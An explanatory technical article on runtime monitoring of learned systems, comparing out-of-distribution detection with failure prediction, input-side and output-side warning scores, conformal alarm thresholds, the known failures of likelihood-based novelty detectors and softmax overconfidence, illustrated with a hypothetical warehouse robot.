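# Output-side and input-side signals for detecting when an AI system is out of its depth

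## Novelty, competence and the places where a system can be watched

Runtime monitoring means checking an AI system while it works, so that a person or a simpler mechanism can step in before a mistake does harm. Engineers have long monitored aircraft and industrial plants, where they can measure a machine's state and specify in advance which states are safe. Learned systems are harder to monitor. Nobody can list the images on which a vision network will go wrong, and such networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Researchers therefore compute a warning score at every step, which should rise when the system is out of its depth, meaning that it is likely to fail at its task if left alone. If the score passes a set level, the monitor raises an alarm, and a robot stops, a pilot takes over or a language model declines to answer.

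A monitor can compute such a score from the system's inputs, the internals of its network, its outputs, or the effects of its actions on the world. The choice of source largely determines which failures the monitor can detect.

### A new situation need not be a dangerous one

An operator wants to know whether the system will fail, but it is often easier to compute whether the situation is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data in some stated respect, such as the lighting or the objects present. Novelty became a stand-in for failure because networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse as the data becomes less similar.

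*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measures how well novelty stands in for error in image classifiers. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs the model answers correctly, and compares this with the set of familiar inputs. The researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every new image and accepts every familiar one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would stop. In the tests most favourable to the detector, the new images showed kinds of object that the classifier had no label for, so every answer on them was wrong. The median share of errors stopped in these tests was still below 93%, and the remaining errors were on familiar images. With blurred or brightened images, and with images altered to fool the classifier, the detector stopped a smaller share of errors and also rejected many correct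 answers. Because the simulated detector was already perfect, better novelty detection cannot fix either problem.

"New" is also a vague word. One of the classifiers in that study was right on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% at double brightness, 55.2% at triple and 37.9% at quadruple, and nothing in those figures marks the point where the images become new. Failure is easier to test for, at least where correct answers are on record. A model can also fail without any change in conditions. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that a model can do badly on inputs that were merely rare in its training data. They add that the competence of the whole robot is what ultimately matters, and the learned model may be only one part of it.

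The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways, which can be illustrated with an imaginary warehouse robot that fetches parcels and takes them to a loading bay. Its policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, is a neural network that receives camera images and outputs steering commands. A rollout is one complete attempt, ending in success, failure or timeout. During training, the parcel was always at the far end of the aisle.

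| | The robot succeeds | The robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The observation is familiar** | Case D: two equally good routes | Case C: a waxed floor |
| **The observation is new** | Case A: repainted walls | Case B: a moved parcel |

In case A, someone has repainted the walls. Every image differs from the training images, but the robot still fetches its parcel, so any alarm would be false.

In case B, the parcel is halfway along the aisle. Driving to the far end always worked in training, so the network never learned to represent parcels, and the robot drives past it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a video-game agent trained with a coin always at the far right kept running right when the coin was elsewhere.

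In case C, the cleaners have waxed the floor. It looks the same, but the wheels slip and the robot slides into a rack. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) separate changes to what an agent observes (the paint) from changes to how its surroundings respond to its actions (the wax). Anyone who calls a situation novel should therefore always say in what respect.

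In case D, a pillar stands in the way, and the routes to its left and right are equally short. The people who demonstrated the task used both. The policy gives each route half the probability, so the action is uncertain although nothing is wrong.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) sorts robot rollouts into the four groups of this grid to see whether a score rises with failure or only with novelty.

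### One step, from the camera to the floor

A single step of the robot offers five places to take a reading.

The step begins with an observation, here a camera image. A monitor can compare this image with the training images before the policy runs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared four simple properties (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and raised an alarm when any property fell in the extreme tails of its distribution in the training data.

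The policy then turns the image into activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute. An activation signal is a score that measures how unusual these numbers are.

The last layer turns the activations into probabilities for the possible actions. The spread of these probabilities gives an uncertainty score, commonly the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. At the pillar, where each route has half the probability, the entropy is 1 bit, but it would be about 0.14 bits if one route had 98%.

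The next place to watch is the chosen action. Many robot policies plan an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and replan before the chunk runs out, so successive chunks overlap. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the overlapping parts differ. For example, a robot may pass an obstacle on either side, but it should not keep switching between them.

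Finally, the wheels turn and a new image arrives. A transition signal compares this result with the one a separate world model predicted from the earlier observation and the action.

An input-side signal, strictly defined, is a warning score computed from observations alone, without the monitored model. An output-side signal is computed from anything that model produces, including its activations, uncertainty or actions. If a score could still be computed after the model's weights were deleted, it is input-side. Activation signals therefore count as output-side, even when they come from an early layer. Dario and colleagues draw the line in the same place, with good reason, because an odd pattern of activations may come from a strange image or from the model's misreading of an ordinary one, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them. A transition signal depends on the monitored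 model's action, the world's response and a second model, so it is best treated as a separate class.

Dario and colleagues monitored a network that locates the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Their input-side monitor caught errors amounting to 4.1% of all images, but also rejected another 15.0% on which the network was right. An activation monitor caught 4.0% and wrongly rejected 6.6%. Together they caught 7.1%, so they mostly caught different errors. Under heavy artificial noise, the network's error rate rose to 81.6%. The activation monitor then caught errors on only 4.7% of the images, while the input-side monitor rejected every image, whether the network was right or wrong. These were simple monitors tested on one task, and both missed most of the errors on the images without added noise.

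Papers do not always label their scores according to this distinction. Römer and colleagues call one of their scores observation-based, although it uses the policy's own frozen image encoder. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), "observations" include visual features trained jointly with the policy. Trinh and colleagues call a detector "observation-based" whether it takes raw images or the agent's second-to-last layer as input. In *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for deciding when a weak agent should hand over to an expert, a detector's "observation space" can contain raw observations, the agent's hidden features or a mixture. Scores computed from the policy's features are activation signals, whatever they are called. This matters a great deal in case B, because if the encoder's output leaves out the parcel, every score computed from that output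 will miss it too.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The robot at the pillar has a harmless kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, which comes from real randomness or, as here, from several equally good answers. More data would not remove it, and the policy would still be split between left and right after a million more demonstrations. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. A monitor usually needs to measure the epistemic part, but a policy's action probabilities combine the two. Römer and colleagues note that action uncertainty can be temporarily high even in successful rollouts because the demonstrations varied.

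The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the textbook wording suggests. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warned that neither notion is absolute and that a change of setting can turn one into the other. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, observes that an extra measurement can do this. If the policy also received the position of the waiting van, for example, one route round the pillar might become clearly better. Definitions also conflict. When a model is too simple for its task, some researchers call the resulting error aleatoric because more data will not remove it, while others reject that label because a better model would. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes this disagreement and concludes that the boundary between the two kinds can shift.

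*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the claim that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty. It describes ignorance that no amount of data from the same source can remove, though one sample from elsewhere would. It therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more samples can reduce from epistemic uncertainty that requires a different source. The moved parcel is an example of the second kind. In the training warehouse, "drive to the parcel" and "drive to the end of the aisle" always led to the same spot. Another year of such trips could not distinguish the two rules, but a single trip with the parcel somewhere else could.

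### From a score to an alarm

The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more successes. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without failure in which the monitor raises an alarm, which is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the warehouse robot fails on 20 trips in 1,000 and the monitor has a false alarm rate of 5%. The 980 good trips then produce 49 false alarms, so even if the monitor catches all 20 failures, 49 of its 69 alarms are false.

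Researchers use the AUROC to judge a score without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The figure means little unless the reader knows what counted as "bad" in the test. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on spotting new images and on spotting the classifier's errors, and the two comparisons favoured different monitors.

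Detection delay is the time between the start of a problem and the alarm, so measuring it requires someone to judge when the problem started. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) averaged three annotators' judgements for every failure except those the researchers had deliberately caused in simulation. Other robotics papers, including Römer and colleagues', count from the beginning of the rollout, which gives a detection time rather than a delay. A bad monitor can score well on either measure. A monitor that sounds at the first step of every rollout has a perfect detection time, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that one that almost never sounds can also score well, because the average covers only the failures it caught.

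Because failures are scarce and varied, many robotics groups set the threshold from successful rollouts alone, using conformal calibration. For example, a group with 19 successful trips by the warehouse robot would record the highest score reached at any step of each trip, then sort the 19 maxima from smallest to largest. For a false alarm target of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest maximum, since (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18.

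If the next successful trip is exchangeable with the 19, meaning that all 20 could have come in any order with equal probability, its maximum is equally likely to take any place when the 20 maxima are ranked from lowest to highest. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. In general, with N rollouts and a target α, the threshold is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest maximum, where the brackets mean rounding up. Huang and colleagues used 19 rollouts with a 5% target, which makes the threshold the largest of the 19 maxima. A 5% target is the strictest that 19 rollouts allow, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

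Taking the maximum over the whole rollout is essential because a threshold that successful rollouts cross on only 1% of steps would produce an alarm in 87% of 200-step rollouts if the steps were independent. The "+ 1" also matters when there are few rollouts. With ten rollouts and a 10% target, the rule selects the largest maximum, whereas the plain 90% point is the second largest, which gives an actual false alarm probability of 2 in 11, or 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the "+ 1" and so treats its stated level as approximate.

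Even the exact rule meets the target false alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 rollouts and a 10% target, about one calibration set in twelve gives a threshold whose actual false alarm rate is above 20%.

The guarantee covers only rollouts like those used for calibration. If someone repaints the walls, the next trip is no longer exchangeable with the 19 calibration rollouts, and the 10% guarantee no longer holds, just when an operator might rely on it. Xu and colleagues saw this on real robots. They calibrated on familiar conditions, then gave the robots either a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar spatula or a towel of a new colour. Most of their scores did worse, and at times nearly every successful rollout set off an alarm. They attribute this to the slow, jerky motion of many successful rollouts in the new conditions. Recalibrating on successes from the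 new conditions helped, but an operator has to collect those first.

The guarantee does not cover how many failures a monitor catches, because the calculation includes no failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. Huang and colleagues calibrated two scores from the same world model on the same successful rollouts. With images from the robot's wrist camera, one score caught 95.6% of 320 failed rollouts and raised false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful ones. The other raised no false alarms but caught only 4.1% of the failures.

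## Detecting unfamiliar observations

Building an input-side monitor requires only a set of training observations and a way to measure how far a new observation is from them, so the same monitor would work for any policy trained on the same data. Methods differ in how they measure this distance, and the choice matters most for images.

### Four ways to score an observation

Density estimation treats the training observations as samples from a probability distribution and estimates how densely that distribution covers each region. The classical version, kernel density estimation, places a small bump over each of the N training points and adds the bumps up:

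p̂(x) = (1 / (N hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here K is the shape of a bump, h its width and d the number of dimensions. The warning score is −log p̂(x), which is high where training points are sparse. This method works poorly in thousands of dimensions, so for images researchers usually train a neural network to estimate the density. A normalising flow, for example, is an invertible network that turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and these numbers should look like random draws from a bell curve. The density of the image is the density of those numbers, corrected for how much the network stretches or squeezes space.

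An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an observation into a short code, and the decoder rebuilds the observation from the code. Training on normal data reduces the average squared difference between original and copy. This difference, called the reconstruction error, later serves as the warning score. The hope is that a network trained only on normal data will copy anything else badly.

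*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct inputs far from its training data. In a simple version of the paper's example, the training points lie on the diagonal of a plane, from (1, 1) to (10, 10). The encoder reduces each point to the average of its coordinates, and the decoder outputs that average twice, which reproduces the training points exactly. The nearby point (4, 6) is reconstructed as (5, 5), an error of 1 in each coordinate. The point (1000, 1000) is reconstructed with no error, although it is a hundred times as far from the origin as the farthest training point. The paper proves that a fully trained linear autoencoder has such zero-error points at any distance from its data. Networks with the common ReLU units can behave in the same way, because beyond the edge of the data no more units switch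 on or off and the network becomes linear.

In one experiment, an autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s had a reconstruction error of 0.014 on an artificial image that resembled none of these digits, while its lowest error on a normal digit was 8.47. Whether this problem occurred depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits. An operator cannot tell from normal data alone whether a particular autoencoder will fail on future inputs.

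Nearest-neighbour distance requires no training. The monitor stores the training observations and scores a new one by its distance to the closest, minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖. A point far from all the data always gets a high score, so this method cannot fail the way the autoencoder does. Its weakness is that it needs a distance measure that is small between situations that call for the same behaviour and large between those that do not.

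Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) trains a network φ to map normal observations close to one centre c. Training minimises the average of ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖², and a new observation's score is its squared distance from c. A network that mapped every input to c would fit the training data perfectly but detect nothing, so designers fix c before training and leave out the constant terms that make this solution easy to reach. Deep SVDD counts as input-side only if it receives raw observations rather than the policy's features.

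Such scores detect some faults better than others. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander whose observation is eight numbers, such as its position, speed and tilt. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, introduced nine kinds of fault, and compared the scores after each fault with scores from the same moments of fault-free flights. Kernel density estimation did best when the readings jumped to a new range (AUROC 0.997). It also did best when an engine command got stuck (0.919), because the lander soon drifted into unusual positions.

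Delayed observations were much harder to detect. A reading that arrives up to ten steps late is still a normal reading, so its density does not indicate a fault. The best AUROC for this fault was 0.697, from a transition model, which also uses the action. Averaged over all nine faults, the AUROC was 0.730 for kernel density estimation, 0.705 for the autoencoder and 0.874 for the transition model.

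### House numbers that score as more familiar than the training photographs

Density models once looked like a natural safeguard for image classifiers. The proposal was to train one on the classifier's training images and refuse any new image to which it assigned a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using two standard collections of small colour images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, including dogs, ships and trucks, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs.

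Glow, a normalising flow, assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10. Likelihood here is measured in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a more likely image. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits and the photographs 3.464. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value amounts to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. A monitor that rejected images with low densities would have rejected the photographs and accepted the house numbers.

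Two other types of density model gave the same result, and a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Stopping the training early did not prevent this. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs, so the effect ran in only one direction.

### Two explanations from 2019, each with a repair

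The same group soon proposed an explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), based on the difference between density and probability. The probability of a region depends on both its density and its volume, and in high-dimensional spaces the volume dominates.

If 3,072 independent values are each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where every value is 0. But the squares of the values average about 1, so nearly every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 units from that point, and practically none lies near it. The region where the samples fall is called the typical set. If the centre represents a uniformly grey picture, that picture has the highest density, yet a model that sampled this way would almost never produce it. House numbers may likewise have high density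 under the CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set, since the images it generated never looked like house numbers.

The fix is to reject likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. The score is |−log p(x) − H|, where H is the average of −log p over the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues applied it mainly to batches of images, averaging their log-likelihoods first. With about 1% false alarms, their test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten. But with a model trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, it flagged only 20% of batches of ten CIFAR-10 images. With a model trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 photographs almost coincided, so no threshold could separate them. Batches are also a problem for robots, because the test assumes independent samples and successive camera frames are nearly identical.

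Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, argued that models give some unfamiliar images high likelihoods because the images are simple. They ranked a dozen image collections by likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10. Single-colour images ranked highest and random noise lowest. When they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour, the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. They measured complexity by the size of the image file after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this measure and likelihood was below −0.9, so ranking the images by how small their compressed files were would have given nearly the same order as ranking them by likelihood.

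Their repair subtracts the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

The compressor serves as a general-purpose model of images, and the score depends on how much worse the trained model does than the compressor. A plain image takes few bits to encode under either model, so plainness alone no longer gives it a low score. On images of house numbers, the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.083 to 0.950.

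Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, connect the two accounts with a standard identity. If new data come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P is

−KL(Q‖P) − H(Q)

The first term measures the mismatch between the new data and the model. The second, H(Q), is the entropy of the new data, which is low for simple images. Suppose a model fits its training photographs perfectly and their entropy is 4 bits per dimension, so their average log-likelihood is −4. New images with an entropy of 1 and a mismatch of 2 then average −3, and look more familiar than the photographs. Subtracting a second model's log-likelihood removes H(Q), which is why the compressor helps. The typicality test corrects only for the entropy of the training data, so the new images would pass it if their mismatch were 3, because they would also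 average −4.

A competing explanation is that the models are badly fitted. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that this may be partly right. If the new images do not overlap with the familiar ones at all, a perfect model would assign them zero likelihood, which real models do not do.

### What later work says of the repairs

*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) still reports the original failure in Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on faces, most strongly when the new images are simpler than the training images. The failure also appears outside photography. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of brain recordings, the segments with the highest likelihood were completely flat lines.

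This failure is rare, however, in ordinary tables of data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared 14 detectors on 47 tables. The likelihood of a simple flow had the best mean AUROC, 0.858, against 0.769 for Deep SVDD. They attribute this to lower dimension and weaker correlation, since most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, whereas a small photograph has thousands of values and each pixel resembles its neighbours. Their criterion is somewhat lenient because it counts a failure only when most rival detectors do clearly better. A table on which likelihood scored below 0.5 did not count because most rivals also scored below 0.5. Even so, a density score looks far more promising for a robot that reads a few dozen sensors than for one that relies on a camera.

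*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from applying one of the repairs, the typicality test, to single images with a newer type of model. The new data were house numbers and plain images, the cases the test was designed for. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tried more combinations, again with single images and a modern flow, and added their own method. The table gives AUROCs from their experiments.

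| Training images | New images | Raw likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | Their noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The complexity correction and typicality both work on the pair of datasets that made the problem famous, but neither is reliable on others. With a model trained on faces, the complexity correction did worse than the uncorrected likelihood. Typicality still depended on how plain an image was, and the images it ranked as most unusual were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

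A flow converts an image into numbers that should look like independent draws from a bell curve. The noise test in the last column checks whether they do, without using the likelihood. Each image gives 3,072 numbers, which is enough to test a single image. One part of the test compares the spread of the numbers with the bell curve, and the other checks for patterns among them. The test had the best result in all four rows, though 0.671 on faces would still mean many missed images or many false alarms. Plain backgrounds remain a weakness here too, because the flow fails to turn them into proper noise even when the image is familiar.

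Bomatter and colleagues also warn that resizing images can distort such comparisons. The face images are larger than the CIFAR-10 photographs, so researchers have to resize one set. An earlier detector separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs but 0.502 when they shrank the face images, apparently because it had been detecting blur.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

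A monitor also needs a way to respond once it has raised an alarm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent that asks a mentor what to do whenever its situation is unfamiliar. The agent starts with no knowledge, and nobody resets it after an error. Some mistakes are irreversible, so it cannot rely on trial and error.

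The agent acts for T steps, and at each step it observes a state described by n numbers. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent keeps a record of earlier states in which it asked a mentor for help because they were unfamiliar. If the mentor chose the proposed action in a recorded state within a distance ε of the present one, the agent carries out that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor what to do, follows the answer, and adds the state and the answer to its record.

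The restriction to the same action is essential. If the mentor once braked at this spot, the agent has learned that braking is safe there but has learned nothing about accelerating. The restriction also means the test is not purely input-side, because the agent being monitored proposes the action.

For T steps and a state of n numbers, the threshold is ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Over a million steps, ε is 0.01 for a state of two numbers, such as a position on a floor, and about 0.22 for a state of eight, like the moon lander's. More dimensions lead to more questions despite the larger threshold, because the space to cover grows much faster. If the states fill a region about one unit across, covering it takes roughly (1/ε)ⁿ recorded states. Leaving aside constants such as the number of possible actions, that is 10,000 in two dimensions (1% of all steps) and about 215,000 in eight (22%). The learning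 algorithm also asks at random on a share T^(−1/(2n+2)) of steps to get answers to learn from, which is 10% in two dimensions and 46% in eight.

Plaut and colleagues prove that as T grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero, and so does the average reward it loses per step compared with the mentor. They believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that has infinitely many possible states and can make irreversible mistakes. The result only guarantees that the agent does about as well as the mentor, who may be imperfect.

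The proof depends mainly on an assumption called local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor would do in another state s′, its chance of avoiding disaster differs from the mentor's by at most L‖s − s′‖, for some constant L. Advice therefore loses its value gradually as the distance between the states grows. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which usually mean a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable description of the state would have to place the two spots far apart.

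The theorem also requires that the mentor is always available and answers before the agent acts, that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of limited complexity, and that the agent observes the state completely. Either the states must come from distributions that are not too concentrated or, if an adversary may choose them freely, the class must meet a stricter limit. The agent must also be able to compute the distance to the nearest recorded state exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this last requirement to having a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has, and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

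### Why distance is hard to use on images

If the state is a raw 32 × 32 colour image, n = 3,072. For a million steps the formula gives ε ≈ 0.996, and the learning algorithm would ask for help at random on 99.8% of steps. The guarantee still holds in the limit, but over any realistic number of steps the agent would hardly ever act alone.

Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. If each image consists of 3,072 independent random values with variance 1, the distance between two images is about 78, and nearly all pairs fall between 75 and 81. The nearest neighbour is then hardly nearer than any other image. The effect is weaker in real photographs because their pixels are strongly correlated.

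Pixel distance also does not measure what matters for the task, and no amount of data would change that. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If brighter warehouse lights raise every value by 0.1, the image moves a distance of √(3,072 × 0.1²) ≈ 5.5. If instead the parcel, three pixels wide and three high, is in a new place, 27 values change where it used to be and 27 where it is now. If each changes by 0.5, the distance is √(54 × 0.5²) ≈ 3.7, so the parcel's move gets a lower score than the harmless change in lighting.

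The usual remedy is to measure distance or density on an embedding, a compact description of the image computed by a network other than the policy. Results then depend on what the embedding retains. When Kim and colleagues tested detectors on embeddings, the flow likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.953 at finding anomalies among CIFAR-10 images but only 0.584 among images of house numbers. Deep SVDD reached 0.910 and 0.547, respectively.

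### Whether the novelty matters

The main objection to input-side signals is that they raise false alarms, as in case A, where the repainted walls raise the score although the robot succeeds. A better density model would still raise such alarms because the calculation doesn't take the robot's task into account. Even the perfect detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated raised them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish changes that leave the correct answer intact, such as a cartoon instead of a photograph, from new kinds of object for which the model has no correct answer. A score based only on how unusual the image is cannot separate the two. If the operator raises the threshold until the repainted walls pass, the detector may miss a moved parcel, because the parcel may score lower than the walls.

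A monitor that relies on the policy's own features can miss a change. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A score based on distance in the classifier's feature space had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Telling aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart does not require the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so training did not push the network to learn them. In a separate test with larger classifiers, they trained a simple detector on labelled examples of familiar and new images, using only the classifiers' features. Even this detector could not fully separate the two on the harder datasets, which suggests that the features had lost some of the necessary information.

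An independent monitor does not lose that information. In case B, the camera image shows the moved parcel whether or not the policy's network represents it. This is a good reason to keep an input-side monitor alongside the others, but the monitor may still not raise an alarm, because the parcel may change the score less than a change of lighting does. Li and colleagues criticize classifier features but do not recommend replacing them with density models, which they argue have fundamental limitations of their own.

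Input-side monitoring is most useful when the observation consists of a few meaningful numbers, or when engineers can list in advance the changes likely to cause failure, such as fog on a lens. It cannot detect the problem in case C, because the waxed floor looks just like the dry one.

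## Uncertainty in the system's outputs

A network that chooses between actions computes how strongly it favours each one, so a monitor can turn these outputs into a warning score with almost no extra computation. A change in the surroundings, such as repainted walls, raises the score only if it changes how strongly the network favours the available actions. But the score helps only if the network becomes less certain when it is about to fail, which does not always happen.

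### Four scores from the same logits

A classifier's last layer computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest score is the maximum probability. The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest. A low value of either score is a warning sign. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, uses all the probabilities pₖ and is high when they are evenly spread. Energy, −ln Σ exp(zₖ), is computed directly from the logits zₖ and is high when all of them are low.

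The table gives the scores for the logits (2, 1, 0) and for the same logits multiplied by five.

| Score | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (10, 5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Margin | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Entropy | 1.20 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Energy | −2.41 | −10.01 |

The network is now much more certain by every measure, although the ranking of the classes is the same. Unlike the other three measures, energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

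Researchers have to adapt entropy when a system's outputs are not a short list of classes. For language models, they group answers by meaning before computing entropy, and for robots, they estimate the spread of possible action chunks.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of networks becomes almost completely certain on inputs far from their training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

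Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line never returns to one it has left, and there are finitely many, so it eventually enters a last region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, and the gaps between the logits grow linearly with α. If the constants are zero and the logits are (2, 1, 0) at α = 1, they are (10, 5, 0) at α = 5. The top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.99, even though the training set has no data there.

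The theorem states that for almost every direction x and any ε > 0, there is an α at which the network gives some class a probability of at least 1 − ε. As α grows further, this probability tends to 1. The conditions are:

- The network is piecewise linear. It may have fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and average or max pooling, but its output layer must be linear.
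- In no region do two classes have logits with identical slopes, since the gap between them would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition.
- The input can grow without limit. Pixel values cannot, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant before the softmax. It doesn't help here because the gaps between logits still grow without limit, so the same overconfidence appears at a greater distance.

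Hein and colleagues also tried the construction on real networks. They multiplied images of random noise by α until a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs was 99.9% confident, and the median α was 8.1. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. Its average confidence was 82.5% on unscaled, smoothed noise, compared with 94.9% on real test photographs. That is far too high for noise, but the maximum probability still distinguished noise from photographs with an AUROC of 0.827.

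They then trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise and on images close to it. Confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but it stayed at 76.4% on photographs of other kinds of object, which were the new images most like the training data.

### Why confidence often falls instead

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, reported nearly the opposite pattern. As images and texts became more unusual, the outputs of their networks drifted towards a single constant. This constant was often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input at all:

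f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data and L is the loss, the penalty that training minimises. For an ordinary classifier, f* assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10%, and the entropy is 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten classes.

The researchers tested convolutional networks and transformers, using eight datasets and three loss functions. To measure how unusual a new set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the networks' predictions tended to be to the constant.

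Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to a few directions found in activations from training inputs. Activations from unusual inputs lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to f*. In the earlier example, shrinking the logits to a fifth of their size gives (0.4, 0.2, 0) and a top probability of 0.40, not far from an even split.

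Some of the networks predicted a range for a quantity instead of a class, and their ranges became wider on strange inputs. This is expected if the outputs approach f*, and it is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs get smaller on such inputs.

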